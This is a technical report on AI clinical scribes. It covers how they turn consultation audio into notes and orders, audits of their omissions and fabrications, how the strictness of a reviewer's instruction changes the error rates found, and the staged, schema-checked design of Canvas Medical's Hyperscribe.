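# Governable AI scribes: structured outputs, traceable stages and bounded actions in clinical documentation

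## How does an AI scribe write the record, and where does it go wrong?

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation between a clinician and a patient and drafts clinical documentation from it. Vendors often call it "ambient" because it runs in the background during the consultation. It usually produces a clinical note, a written account of one visit that covers what the patient reported, what the clinician found on examination, what the clinician thinks is wrong and what happens next. The note goes into the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's chart and that clinicians use to place orders and prescriptions.

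Many people besides its author rely on a clinical note. ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, lists continuity of care, communication between providers, billing and audit among the purposes of clinical documentation. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) describes how errors and omissions in notes pass into handoffs, coding and the decisions of clinicians who never met the patient.

Scribes sell because writing the record takes time. How widely they are used depends on whether you count hospitals or physicians. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), by two Emory University researchers, covers the 2,784 US hospitals that use software from Epic, the country's largest EHR vendor. By June 2025, 1,744 of them (62.6%) belonged to a health system that had installed an ambient tool or was installing one. That figure measures access, and individual use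 is lower. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, 28% of 1,692 respondents said they used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Doximity, which sells a scribe, reported that 29% of surveyed physicians used voice documentation tools in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April.

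The gap between access and use can be wide within a single organisation. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes an academic health system that gave more than 2,400 clinicians a scribe on one day in January 2025; ten weeks later they were using it for 20.1% of visit notes. *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned — in a good way* (Bruce, 2026) reports that uptake at Stanford Health Care has since reached 48%, compared with the 30% executives had expected. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November that the newest survey had found a surge in physicians' use of AI in general.

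### From conversation to signed note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the basic sequence that most commercial products share. A microphone in a phone or laptop picks up the sound in the room, and the device turns the signal into numbers by measuring it thousands of times a second. Speech recognition software then converts the numbers into words. Several word sequences may fit the same stretch of sound, so the software picks one that suits both the audio and the patterns in its training data. Further processing groups the speech by voice and gives each voice a role, such as clinician or patient. The result is a timed transcript with the speakers labelled.

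A language model then drafts the note from the transcript and instructions about its format. It builds the draft piece by piece, each time predicting a likely continuation of the text so far. The clinician reads, edits and signs the draft.

One example is Berta, an open-source scribe from the University of Alberta and the province's health service (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, *Berta*, 2026). An emergency physician opens a session in an app and records the encounter. In the Alberta deployment, a speech model called WhisperX transcribed the audio, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote a free-text draft to a template such as "full visit" or "handover". The physician corrected the draft and pasted it into the EHR by hand. Between November 2024 and July 2025, 198 physicians ran 22,148 sessions this way. Vaid and colleagues built Berta partly because, in their view, a hospital that buys a commercial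 scribe cannot audit how its models behave.

The default safeguard in this workflow is the clinician's signature. Clinicians remain responsible for whatever they sign, as Kuhn notes, and some regulation relies on that. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the regulator's position depends on the review taking place.

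Errors can enter before the clinician sees the note. Each stage works only from the output of the one before it, so an early mistake can carry through all the later stages. The microphone doesn't capture a wince, a pointed finger, or reasoning that the clinician doesn't say aloud. Speech recognition is also less accurate for some patients than for others; Kuhn cites a study of home-health visits that found poorer transcription for Black patients than for White patients. Speaker labelling can attribute correctly transcribed words to the wrong person, turning a clinician's question into a patient's statement. The language model can reverse a denial or state a guess as fact. Its prose reads smoothly even when it contains errors from earlier stages, which gives a tired reader little reason to stop and check.

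### Four kinds of error

Most audits of scribes sort errors into four classes. An *omission* is something the consultation established that the note leaves out. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the clinician tells the patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis, but the note records only the resulting advice and no diagnosis. An *unsupported addition* is something in the note that has no basis in the consultation. In the recording of a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer to the allergy question is inaudible, but the note lists a definite aspirin allergy. That entry could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin from a patient with a suspected heart attack.

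A *wrong output* misstates something that did come up. For example, the note records a heart tracing (an ECG) as already performed when the clinician still has to arrange it with reception. *Misplaced text* is accurate but either under the wrong heading or irrelevant to the visit. One reviewer objected to a draft that dwelt on steroid injections unrelated to the case.

That last example comes from an early test of two commercial products, *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025). Biro and colleagues turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. While the scribe listened, a medical resident read the physician's part and a researcher read the patient's. The resident then checked the draft. The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

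Biro and colleagues also explain why omissions may be the hardest errors for a signing clinician to spot. The clinician has to recall the missing information, perhaps several patients later, whereas a wrong statement is visible on the screen. Automated checkers miss most omissions too.

The four classes do not cover every error. In another consultation from *One note in three*, the clinician proposes a thumb splint, immediately withdraws the suggestion and chooses a wrist brace, but the note records the thumb splint as applied. The software treated a withdrawn remark as the final decision, which is neither an invention nor a mishearing.

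### The August 2026 census

Fox and colleagues counted such failures in three commercial scribes, which they label A, B and C. They work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, but they used none of its products in the measurement. They put the same 142 consultations through each scribe and collected 565 notes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of UK primary care with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 were simulated US outpatient visits, and the team wrote the other 40. Scribes B and C received replayed audio. Scribe A received the transcript as text and returned two notes for each consultation, one per template. None of the scribes had access to a patient record.

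The error count had two stages. In the first, a language model, Claude Opus 5, checked every note in twelve separate passes. In each of the first eleven, it looked for one known kind of failure, such as a wrong dose or a record of an examination that never took place, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors, of which 5,898 passed its own filter for importance.

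In the second stage, two models from different developers, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reviewed each remaining candidate. Both received the full note and transcript and were told to refute the candidate if there was any defensible case for doing so. A candidate that both models upheld counted as a verified failure. The two models disagreed on 812 candidates, and a third model decided those. This left 618 findings, roughly one candidate in ten. Because two passes could catch the same mistake, the team estimates that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

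Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6) had at least one verified failure. The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Fox and colleagues reasonably decline to rank the products on these rates, because Scribe A did not have to process audio. The consultations they wrote themselves, many of which included deliberate traps, had lower failure rates than the recorded ones, so the traps did not inflate the overall rate.

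The test conditions contributed to some of the failures. When a patient's name was inaudible, the scribes tended to make one up; one called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. When a patient said the pain began "yesterday", one scribe wrote a date in August 2026, calculated from the day of the test. A scribe connected to an EHR would normally know the patient's name and the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8% (20.8 to 29.0). That figure is still not an estimate for a connected product, because a patient record might not have prevented all of those errors and might have prevented others.

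The remaining findings are clinically serious. The largest group, 111 findings from 33 consultations, concerns allergies and medication lists. Another 42 findings come from ten consultations where a physical examination was impossible but scribes B and C documented one. On one of these telephone calls, the clinician said that an examination would normally come next but was impossible, but the note contains an examination section describing the rash.

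Two clinicians then checked samples of the panel's work without knowing which items the panel had upheld. A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. The samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. The panel may be rejecting real errors, or clinicians may tend to accept whatever a checker shows them, since between them the two accepted 45 of 46 items. The study design cannot separate these explanations.

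The study also had no clinician-written notes for the same consultations, so the 31.3% can't show whether scribes do worse than doctors. It assessed only drafts and didn't measure how many of the 618 findings a clinician would have caught before signing.

### How the review standard sets the count

The rejected candidates point to a larger problem, which Fox and colleagues tested by having Claude Opus 5 review all 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes a second time. They changed only the review instruction, keeping the model, evidence and settings the same.

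The original, strict instruction ruled out paraphrases, documentation conventions, justified clinical inferences and anything clinically immaterial, and added: "Default to REFUTED if you are uncertain." The lenient one set the standard of an informal reviewer just before sign-off: "would you flag this back to the person who wrote it?" Minor and arguable errors now counted. The model verified 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one.

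| Review standard, same 1,295 candidates | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel with tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The large jump makes sense because few of the candidates are flat contradictions between transcript and note. Most are discrepancies that a reasonable person could either accept or send back, and the strict instruction resolves every such doubt in the scribe's favour. The effect is clearest for text under the wrong heading. The strict panel verified 4.3% of those candidates in the sample and the lenient reviewer 88.5%, presumably because a misfiled sentence is easy to excuse but also plainly worth fixing. In total, 902 candidates went from rejected to verified, and none went from verified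 to rejected.

Neither figure is the true error rate, and Fox and colleagues don't claim that either is. They had no outside standard of truth, and the lenient result comes from one model answering once per candidate. But the experiment does show how much an error rate can depend on the reviewer, which affects how to interpret other figures in this field.

Biro and colleagues found errors in 70% of drafts in a January 2025 paper, and the census found verified failures in 31.3% of notes in August 2026. These figures don't show whether scribes improved, stayed the same or got worse, because the two studies didn't share a standard for what counts as an error. The residents in the earlier study used their own judgment, and nobody measured how strict they were. In the census, the products score anywhere from 28% to 97% depending on the instruction.

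Omissions also make up a smaller share of errors in the census (23.1%) than in earlier audits with human reviewers (54% to 86%). The census panel upheld 24.6% of candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of candidate omissions. A reviewer can settle a fabrication by searching the transcript, whereas judging an omission requires a view about what the note should have contained. Reviewers can also define an omission in different ways. When the team re-examined 40 rejected omissions, it found that ten had been rejected because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor reading only the relevant section might well count those facts as missing.

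When two studies count the same thing, their results are similar. In a clinic pilot by Taylor and colleagues, physicians assessed their own AI drafts and found an accidental omission in 18% of notes. The corresponding figure in the census is 15.4%.

A quoted error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the unit of counting, the kinds of error reviewers looked for and the wording of the standard they applied. Vendors often omit the wording of the standard. One vendor advertised that its scribe captured 90.2% of relevant items, but Fox and colleagues found that the calculation counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.

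### What a finished note leaves unexplained

Once a reviewer has confirmed an error, the hospital or vendor needs to know how it got there, and a free-text note rarely helps. In one consultation in the census, the clinician prescribes Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, but Scribe C's note lists cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The speech recogniser may have mistranscribed an unusual brand name. It may equally have got the name right, and the language model may then have replaced it with a more common drug that starts with a similar sound. The note looks identical in both cases, but a speech recognition error calls for better audio or a drug vocabulary for the recogniser, while a language model error calls for a change to the model or its instructions.

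The false aspirin allergy is even harder to trace, because the error could also have come from speaker labelling. If a clinician's question about aspirin were labelled as the patient's speech, the language model could treat it as an answer.

The missing gastroenteritis diagnosis, by contrast, cannot be a speech recognition error, because Scribe A received the transcript as text. Scribe A dropped diagnoses under both of its templates, while the other two products dropped none. Fox and colleagues attribute the omissions to the way Scribe A formats its notes. They could narrow down the cause this far only because they knew exactly what had gone into the stage that wrote the note.

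Users of an ordinary scribe often do not know what caused an error in the note. The US Government Accountability Office warns in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) that some tools may keep neither recordings nor transcripts, which limits how far providers can check accuracy for themselves. If the software also discards its draft when the clinician signs the note, a later reader cannot tell whether the model wrote a wrong sentence or the clinician introduced it while editing. Finding the cause requires the transcript and every later output leading to the note, which Canvas Medical designed its scribe, Hyperscribe, to keep.

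## What does a scribe built to be governed look like?

Canvas Medical, which sells an EHR to primary care and specialty practices, launched an AI scribe called Hyperscribe in 2025. The code is public, and customers can connect a language model of their choice. Andrew Hines, a data scientist, founded the company in 2015 after watching his wife, a family nurse practitioner, struggle with bad medical software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EMR company Canvas Medical launches Hyperscribe, an open source AI copilot*. Hines told the outlet that governance of AI in clinical settings was "abysmal" and that clinicians bore the liability for it.

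Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the design in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. They call Hyperscribe an agent because it drafts orders and other changes to the chart as well as text. Four of the nine authors, including Hines, are Canvas employees or contractors who developed Hyperscribe. The other five were clinician evaluators on the project. Canvas was the only funder. Anyone who reads code can check the description of the architecture against the published software, but the reports of how well Hyperscribe works come from its developers.

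### Governing a system and evaluating it

An evaluation measures how well a system performs at one point in time. The August 2026 census of three scribes was an evaluation, so its results apply to those products as they were that month. A vendor may replace the language model in September. A clinic may start seeing a kind of patient the software was never tested on, or change its workflow in a way that causes errors.

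Shah and colleagues use "governance" to mean monitoring, evaluating, changing and re-evaluating a system for as long as it is in use. This is narrower than the usual sense of laws and oversight boards. The people who do this work are mostly engineers and clinicians, who collect complaints, look for causes and test changes before releasing them. Shah and colleagues cite a review of 35 governance frameworks for healthcare AI and argue that work on such frameworks has produced concepts but little data from systems in use.

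They define governability in two parts. The architectural part is how much the design itself helps with that work, through "structured output, inspectable intermediate reasoning, and constrained action spaces". The methodological part is a performance measure that software can compute, so that developers can compare two versions of the system on the same cases.

This definition lists Hyperscribe's own features, so a scribe that has them counts as governable even if nobody finds its mistakes any sooner. A more useful definition of governability is how far a system's design lets people inspect, measure and correct it during use. The listed features are then possible ways to achieve this, and whether they work is an open question. By this definition, a free-text scribe whose owner keeps every transcript and audits a sample each week might be more governable than a highly structured one whose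 logs nobody opens.

Governability is also separate from accuracy, since a scribe can make many errors that are all easy to find and fix, or very few that nobody can explain.

### Commands: what the system has to produce

Hyperscribe produces commands, whereas Berta, the Alberta scribe, produced a block of text that a physician pasted into the record. A command is a structured clinical action that makes one discrete update to the chart. Most commands create their own record. For example, a Diagnose command creates a condition and a Prescribe command creates a prescription, as Canvas Medical explains for developers.

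Canvas had commands before it had a scribe. Clinicians pick them from a menu when writing a note by hand, so Hyperscribe's drafts have the same form as the clinician's own entries and sit beside them in the same note. A clinician must commit each command before it becomes part of the record. Until then, a prescription or lab order is not sent, according to Canvas Medical's *Introduction to Commands*.

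Canvas Medical's *Which commands does Hyperscribe support?* lists 34 command types. Some place orders (LabOrder, ImagingOrder, Refer), some change the patient's standing lists (Allergy, StopMedication, ResolveCondition), and others hold the parts of a traditional note, such as HistoryOfPresentIllness and Plan.

These types vary widely in how much structure they have. In Canvas Medical's developer reference, *Commands*, a prescription has separate fields for the drug code, the directions, the quantity, the number of refills, whether the pharmacist may substitute a generic, and the prescriber. A Plan has one required field, "narrative", which takes free text. A good part of a Hyperscribe note is therefore still prose written by a language model, and that prose is much less structured than the labelled fields that hold it.

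### Four stages from sound to command

Hyperscribe turns audio into commands in four stages: audio to transcript, transcript to instructions, instructions to parameters, and parameters to commands. A companion paper, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), lists five because it includes the logging of everything the other four do. This report leaves logging out of the count because it adds nothing to the chart.

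**Audio to transcript.** The input is a recording of either an ordinary conversation or a clinician dictating alone. According to Canvas Medical's *How to speak to Hyperscribe*, clinicians don't have to speak in commands. The output is a transcript of utterances, each with a timestamp, a speaker label and the words. Canvas can swap one speech recognition service for another without changing the rest of the pipeline. This stage receives nothing from the patient's chart, so it can't use the medication list, which might help a recogniser get an unusual brand name right if the patient already takes the product.

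**Transcript to instructions.** A language model goes through the labelled transcript and picks out the clinical intents in it. Each becomes an instruction with four fields:

- a unique identifier;
- a number giving the order of detection;
- a type, which corresponds to one of the supported commands;
- a free-text field called "information", which holds the content.

Most of the interpretation happens during instruction detection. The model classifies a remark about a drug as an order, history, a passing thought or small talk, and the type determines what later stages can do with it. Hyperscribe handles a simple encounter in one call to the model. For a complex one, it searches for instructions one section of the note at a time, which keeps each call shorter. Instruction detection is also the slowest step, with a median of 5.9 seconds.

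In principle, the model works from the transcript alone at this point. However, Shah and colleagues also write that patient context limits which action types are available, and they don't explain which patient data they mean. For example, a rule could remove Refill for a patient with no current medications. The chart would then affect which options the model has without the model reading it, but other interpretations are possible.

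**Instructions to parameters.** This stage turns a single instruction into a set of parameters, the field values that its command type requires. A lab order needs a laboratory and test codes, and a prescription needs a drug, directions and a quantity. Terminology services translate everyday words into standard codes, using ICD-10 for diagnoses, RxNorm for medications and SNOMED CT for clinical findings. For example, "high blood pressure" becomes I10, which other software can look up and compare.

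Shah and colleagues name RxNorm for the drug codes, but the current Prescribe command takes a code from FDB, a commercial drug database. Either their description simplifies this step or there is another translation before the command is complete. The discrepancy is minor, but every translation between code systems can introduce the wrong product.

Shah and colleagues give the model only minimal demographics from the chart, to stop it from filling a field with something from the record that nobody said during the visit.

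**Parameters to commands.** The last stage takes the parameters and, for the first time, the full chart. It builds commands that the EHR can execute, each tied to a particular note. It also gathers commands from other sources, such as intake questionnaires, vital signs entered by a medical assistant and note templates, so the scribe's draft can take account of what staff have already recorded.

### Why the chart arrives late

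Suppose a patient's chart lists a penicillin allergy from childhood, and today's conversation is about a rash from a new soap. A model given both at once might record the penicillin allergy as though the patient had just confirmed it. Shah and colleagues call this error anchoring on chart data, and they release the chart gradually to prevent it.

The arrangement should also make errors easier to trace. If penicillin appears among the instructions when nobody mentioned it, either the transcript is wrong or the model made it up. The model can't have copied it from the allergy list, because it had no access to the list.

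Canvas Medical's launch statement, *The Age Old Battle of Healthcare*, also argues that giving AI tools the complete patient context in real time "drastically improves LLM accuracy and reduces hallucinations". This is compatible with the case for releasing the chart late, because the chart can correct a misheard drug name but can also lead a model to document something that never came up. Late release is a compromise between these two effects, and the right compromise probably depends on the task.

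Refills show the drawback of giving the parameter stage so little context. A Refill command needs a code that matches one of the patient's active medications, but a clinician who says "I'll refill your blood pressure tablet" hasn't named a drug. The parameter stage cannot identify the tablet from that sentence and some demographics, so a person or a later step has to supply the drug from the chart. Ordinary clinical conversation contains many similar references, such as "same dose as last time" and "the cream we tried in March".

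It is unknown how many errors the late release prevents and how many it causes. Shah and colleagues compared seven versions of Hyperscribe, but none of those experiments was designed to vary when the chart arrives.

The separation may also be incomplete. Hyperscribe builds commands using the full chart, and commands from earlier in the visit serve as context for later processing. Information from the chart could therefore reach the early stages indirectly, after Hyperscribe has processed the first few minutes of the visit. An investigator who assumed that the instruction stage used only the transcript could be wrong.

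### Writing while the visit is still going on

Most scribes draft a note after the conversation ends, but Hyperscribe cuts the recording into short chunks and sends each one through all four stages while the visit continues. Shah and colleagues call each pass a processing round. Developers can adjust the chunk length and test different settings. The system carries the end of each chunk's transcript into the next so that a sentence split between them doesn't lose its beginning.

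A round takes a median of 8.1 seconds. To keep that time short and predictable, the developers use Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 instead of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Shah and colleagues accept that reasoning models might write better notes.

Unlike a scribe that runs after the visit, one that works in chunks has to produce commands in early rounds without knowing what comes next. A patient may describe tiredness and weight gain in the second minute, and the clinician may not mention an underactive thyroid until the fifteenth. Each new round can therefore change what any previous round produced, so the system can revise the earlier account of the symptoms to reflect the diagnosis without regenerating the whole note.

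Shah and colleagues call this "quadratic revision". The name comes from simple counting. Round 2 can revise one earlier round, round 3 can revise two, and round *n* can revise *n* − 1. Over a visit of *n* rounds the number of possible revisions is

1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2

which is 45 for ten rounds and 190 for twenty. These are opportunities, and most of them presumably go unused. Shah and colleagues don't report how often a later round changes an earlier command, or how often the change is an improvement. Each opportunity to fix an entry is also an opportunity to spoil a correct one. And for anyone investigating an error afterwards, the final wording of a command may be the work of several rounds, so they need to know when it changed as well as at which stage.

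The clinician can intervene throughout. Canvas Medical's *Can I edit my note during my Hyperscribe session?* confirms that users may add and edit commands while recording, but recommends that they stop the recording and wait for the status "ready for review" before they review, edit and commit each command. Waiting helps because Canvas's software can delete an uncommitted command, while a committed one stays in the record and can only be marked as entered in error. If a clinician commits a command halfway through the visit, a later round can no longer delete it, which would be the simplest correction.

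### The four design principles

Shah and colleagues reduce the design to four principles. Every stage outputs data that follows a schema, a formal description of the required fields, types and allowed values, so software can validate the data and ask the model to try again if it doesn't conform. The system keeps the transcript, instructions, parameters and commands as separate intermediate layers, which are the stored outputs that each stage passes to the next. It works within a bounded action space, so it can propose only command types that the EHR can carry out, with checks against the patient's chart. Lastly, developers can score any version's output against a weighted list of criteria that a clinician or a language model has written for that case.

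Unlike the other three, the performance score is part of the testing apparatus. A team could build something similar for a scribe that writes free text, though Shah and colleagues expect this would take some adaptation. A hospital comparing products shouldn't treat the score as a benefit of Hyperscribe's architecture.

Their name for the intermediate layers, "explicit intermediate reasoning", could also mislead. These layers record what each stage produced, so an investigator can see that the model turned a remark into a prescription, but not why. When audit logging is on, the logs add the model's prompt, response and settings. That is often enough to suggest a cause, but the investigator still has to work it out.

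### One order, two runs

In an invented example, a clinician treating a patient for high blood pressure decides to start lisinopril, a common drug for it. Lisinopril can affect the kidneys and raise potassium, so the clinician reconsiders and orders a metabolic panel first, a blood test that checks both. The clinician mentions both decisions within the same chunk.

The command field names in the table come from Canvas Medical's developer reference. Plain words replace most of the codes, and the instruction identifiers are made up.

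| Layer | Correct run | Faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, 14:02, clinician | "For your high blood pressure, let's start lisinopril, 10 milligrams once a day." | The same |
| Transcript, 14:21, clinician | "Actually, let's wait for your kidney results. I'll order a metabolic panel today." | The same |
| Instruction, type Prescription | None | id A1, order 1. Information: lisinopril 10 mg once daily for high blood pressure |
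| Instruction, type LabOrder | id A1, order 1. Information: metabolic panel to check kidneys before starting lisinopril | id A2, order 2. Information: metabolic panel to check kidneys |
| Instruction, type Plan | id A2, order 2. Information: wait for kidney results before starting lisinopril 10 mg daily | id A3, order 3. Information: start lisinopril 10 mg daily, check kidney results |
| Parameters for Prescription | None | fdb_code: lisinopril 10 mg tablet; sig: take one tablet once daily; quantity_to_dispense: 30; refills: 0 |
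| Parameters for LabOrder | lab_partner: the clinic's laboratory; tests_order_codes: metabolic panel; diagnosis_codes: I10; comment: before starting lisinopril | lab_partner: the clinic's laboratory; tests_order_codes: metabolic panel; diagnosis_codes: I10 |
| Parameters for Plan | narrative: "Wait for kidney results before starting lisinopril 10 mg daily." | narrative: "Start lisinopril 10 mg daily. Check kidney results." |
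| Commands in the note, uncommitted | LabOrder, Plan | Prescription (with the patient's usual pharmacy added from the chart), LabOrder, Plan |

In the faulty run, the model misses the word "wait", so the list of instructions is wrong even though the transcript is right. A scribe in the census made the same kind of mistake when it recorded a thumb splint that the clinician had suggested and immediately withdrawn. The later steps process the wrong instruction without further error: the drug code is correct for lisinopril, the directions match the dose, and the Plan agrees with the Prescription.

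The wrong order also gains detail as it moves along. The clinician never mentioned thirty tablets, refills or a pharmacy. A prescription needs a quantity and a number of refills, so the system supplies them, and by the end the draft looks more deliberate than anything the clinician said.

If a free-text scribe made this mistake, it would write "start lisinopril 10 mg daily" in the note, and the clinician would still have to create the order separately. Hyperscribe's structure puts the error in a labelled box, where a reader can notice it, but it also produces an order that is ready to sign, so the clinician can send the error to the pharmacy without having to create the order first.

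The correct run is different if the chunk ends between the two sentences. The first round then contains only the decision to start lisinopril, so it should draft a Prescription. The second round contains "let's wait", so besides adding the LabOrder and the Plan, it has to connect that remark to the Prescription already in the note and remove the Prescription. If it adds the LabOrder and the Plan but leaves the Prescription in place, the note still contains a draft order for a drug the clinician decided to hold back.

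## What does checking outputs against a schema catch?

Software can check an output against a schema without interpreting what the output means. The made-up example below has fields modelled on Canvas's Prescribe command. It uses JSON Schema, a common notation for describing data in JSON, a text format that much software uses to exchange labelled values.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
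    "drug_code":     {"type": "string"},
    "directions":    {"type": "string"},
    "quantity":      {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0},
    "refills":       {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0},
    "substitutions": {"enum": ["allowed", "not_allowed"]}
  },
  "required": ["drug_code", "directions", "quantity",
               "refills", "substitutions"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

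An output must have these five fields and no others. The quantity must be a number above zero, and the refills must be a whole number. The last field, which states whether the pharmacist may supply a generic, must be one of two listed values. The schema doesn't compare the output with the conversation, so a correctly formatted prescription for the wrong drug passes. The lisinopril order that the clinician had decided to hold back would pass too.

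### Two ways to enforce a schema

One way to enforce a schema is to validate the output after generation. The model writes its whole output, then an ordinary program parses it and compares each field with the schema. If the output doesn't fit, the system discards it and calls the model again. Hyperscribe works this way. Shah and colleagues allow up to three retries when the JSON is malformed or breaks the schema, and up to three more when the model call itself fails.

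The other way, constrained decoding, stops the model from writing an invalid output at all. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, set out what happens next. Software works out which tokens the schema permits at that point, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. For a permitted token,

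P(token, constrained) = P(token) / *Z*

where *Z* is the total probability that the model had given to the permitted tokens. The system picks a token from this new distribution and repeats the process for the next one.

Suppose the clinician hasn't mentioned refills, and at the refills field the model gives 60% to null (JSON's empty value), 30% to 0 and 10% to 1. The schema requires a whole number, so the software blocks null and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, *Z* = 0.4, which gives 75% for 0 and 25% for 1. The output is now sure to have a valid entry for refills, but the entry can't be null, which was both the most probable answer and the correct one.

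Constrained decoding saves the time that retries take, but validation can apply rules that are hard to write into a grammar, such as checking that the quantity matches the directions or that a refill is for a drug the patient takes. Validation also lets engineers see in the logs that the model kept putting null in the refills field, whereas a constrained decoder just returns 0 unless someone has arranged to log the blocked probabilities. This favours validation in a system meant to be inspectable.

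Constrained decoding also guarantees less in practice than in theory. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models extract data from meeting transcripts, with and without the provider enforcing the schema. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered it from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The test capped each output at 2,048 tokens, which may explain some of the failures, since an object cut off partway is invalid with or without enforcement.

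### What a 99.6% completion rate measures

Shah and colleagues report how often Hyperscribe's checks failed during their experiments, which covered 823 cases, ten notes per case and seven versions of the software, or 57,610 notes. Of the attempts to generate a note, 6.6% met at least one error. Most errors were either an unexpected output format or a parameter of the wrong type. Retries recovered 94.2% of the errors, which leaves

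0.066 × (1 − 0.942) = 0.0038

or about 0.4% of attempts. The other 99.6% completed. In round numbers, 3,800 attempts ran into trouble, retries rescued 3,580 of them, and 220 failed. (This treats each troubled attempt as having one error, but the result matches the completion rate that Shah and colleagues give.) The figures come from benchmark runs, so they don't show how often a session fails in a clinic with a poor connection.

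A note counts as completed if the pipeline ran to the end and produced output in the right form, even if the note omits the diagnosis or documents an examination nobody performed. When one of the seven versions introduced new schemas for the parameters, the median quality score did not change.

The rate also doesn't show whether the rescued notes are as good as the ones that passed first time. A retry produces a new output, which can differ in content as well as format. If the first attempt puts "a month's supply" in the quantity field and the second puts 30, the type error is gone, but 30 tablets last a month only if the patient takes one a day. If the patient takes one twice a day, the order is for half of what the clinician wanted, and the logs would still record a successful recovery.

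### Which errors get through

Errors in structured output fall into four groups, which need different checks. In the table, a clinician has prescribed amoxicillin, 500 mg three times a day for a week, which comes to 21 capsules.

| Error | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | The output lacks a closing bracket, or opens with "Here is the prescription" | Any JSON parser |
| Type | The quantity is "twenty-one" instead of 21 | The schema |
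| Terminology | The drug code doesn't exist, or it belongs to the 250 mg capsule | A lookup finds the nonexistent code but accepts the 250 mg one |
| Factual | Every field is valid, but the clinician was describing last year's prescription | A comparison with the conversation |

Hyperscribe's completion rate covers the top two rows. The benchmark by Singh and colleagues shows how many errors can remain in the rows below. They gave 20 models 115 questions about meetings, each with a schema for the answer and a transcript with timestamps and speaker labels. A scribe's language model also works from this kind of transcript. GPT-4.1, one of the two models in Hyperscribe, returned valid output 93.0% of the time but got only 19.1% of the values exactly right. The best model got 23.7% exactly right. In one meeting, the participants settled on a target market aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25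 to 35".

The scoring is harsh, giving no credit for "United States" where the answer key has "American", or for correct items in the wrong order. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-4.1 scored 38.0%. Many of the mismatches would therefore do no harm in a chart. On short written passages, the best model reached 83.0% even with exact matching. Singh and colleagues work for a company that had its own model in the test, though it didn't come first.

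*Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer test for a scribe, a competition in which six teams extracted orders from simulated consultations. Each order had a type, a description, a reason and the numbers of the transcript lines it came from. The winning team used GPT-4 with constrained decoding, which nearly guaranteed the right format. It scored 81.8 out of 100 for finding the right orders, on a measure that penalises both missed and made-up ones, but 66.8 for describing them and 29.5 for the reasons. Some of the shortfall reflects ambiguity, because the medically trained annotators who wrote the answer key didn't always agree.

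In one of the consultations, the clinician tells the patient to continue omeprazole, a drug for reflux. The competition's rules don't count this as a new order, but a model that lists it as one still produces output that fits the schema. A schema check can also miss the opposite mistake, where a model lists too few orders. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), the study that produced the dataset, reports that models sometimes merged several lab tests into a single order when the doctor had named them together.

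Similar limits apply to FHIR, the standard format for exchanging health data between systems. FHIR gives each kind of record, such as a condition or a medication request, its own fields and permitted codes. *Large Language Models for Automating Structured Clinical Data Standardization* (2025) tested whether models could match the columns of clinical tables to the right FHIR fields. In a simulated real-world setting, GPT-4o scored between 67.7% and 69.9%, and a Llama model between 54.5% and 57.8%. The input was already structured, so the models didn't also have to interpret speech.

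FHIR's size also makes constrained decoding harder to use. *Infherno* (2025) turns free-text notes into FHIR. Its developers considered generating directly from a schema, but a grammar covering the whole FHIR standard would be a major engineering project. The model instead writes code that assembles the record, and the system adds validation and a search for SNOMED CT codes.

### Real codes that are wrong

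Hyperscribe maps words to three vocabularies with different levels of detail. ICD-10, which US billing depends on, is much coarser than SNOMED CT. RxNorm identifies drugs by ingredient, strength and form, so 250 mg and 500 mg capsules of the same drug have different codes. Once a system has chosen a code, software can look it up and reject it if it doesn't exist.

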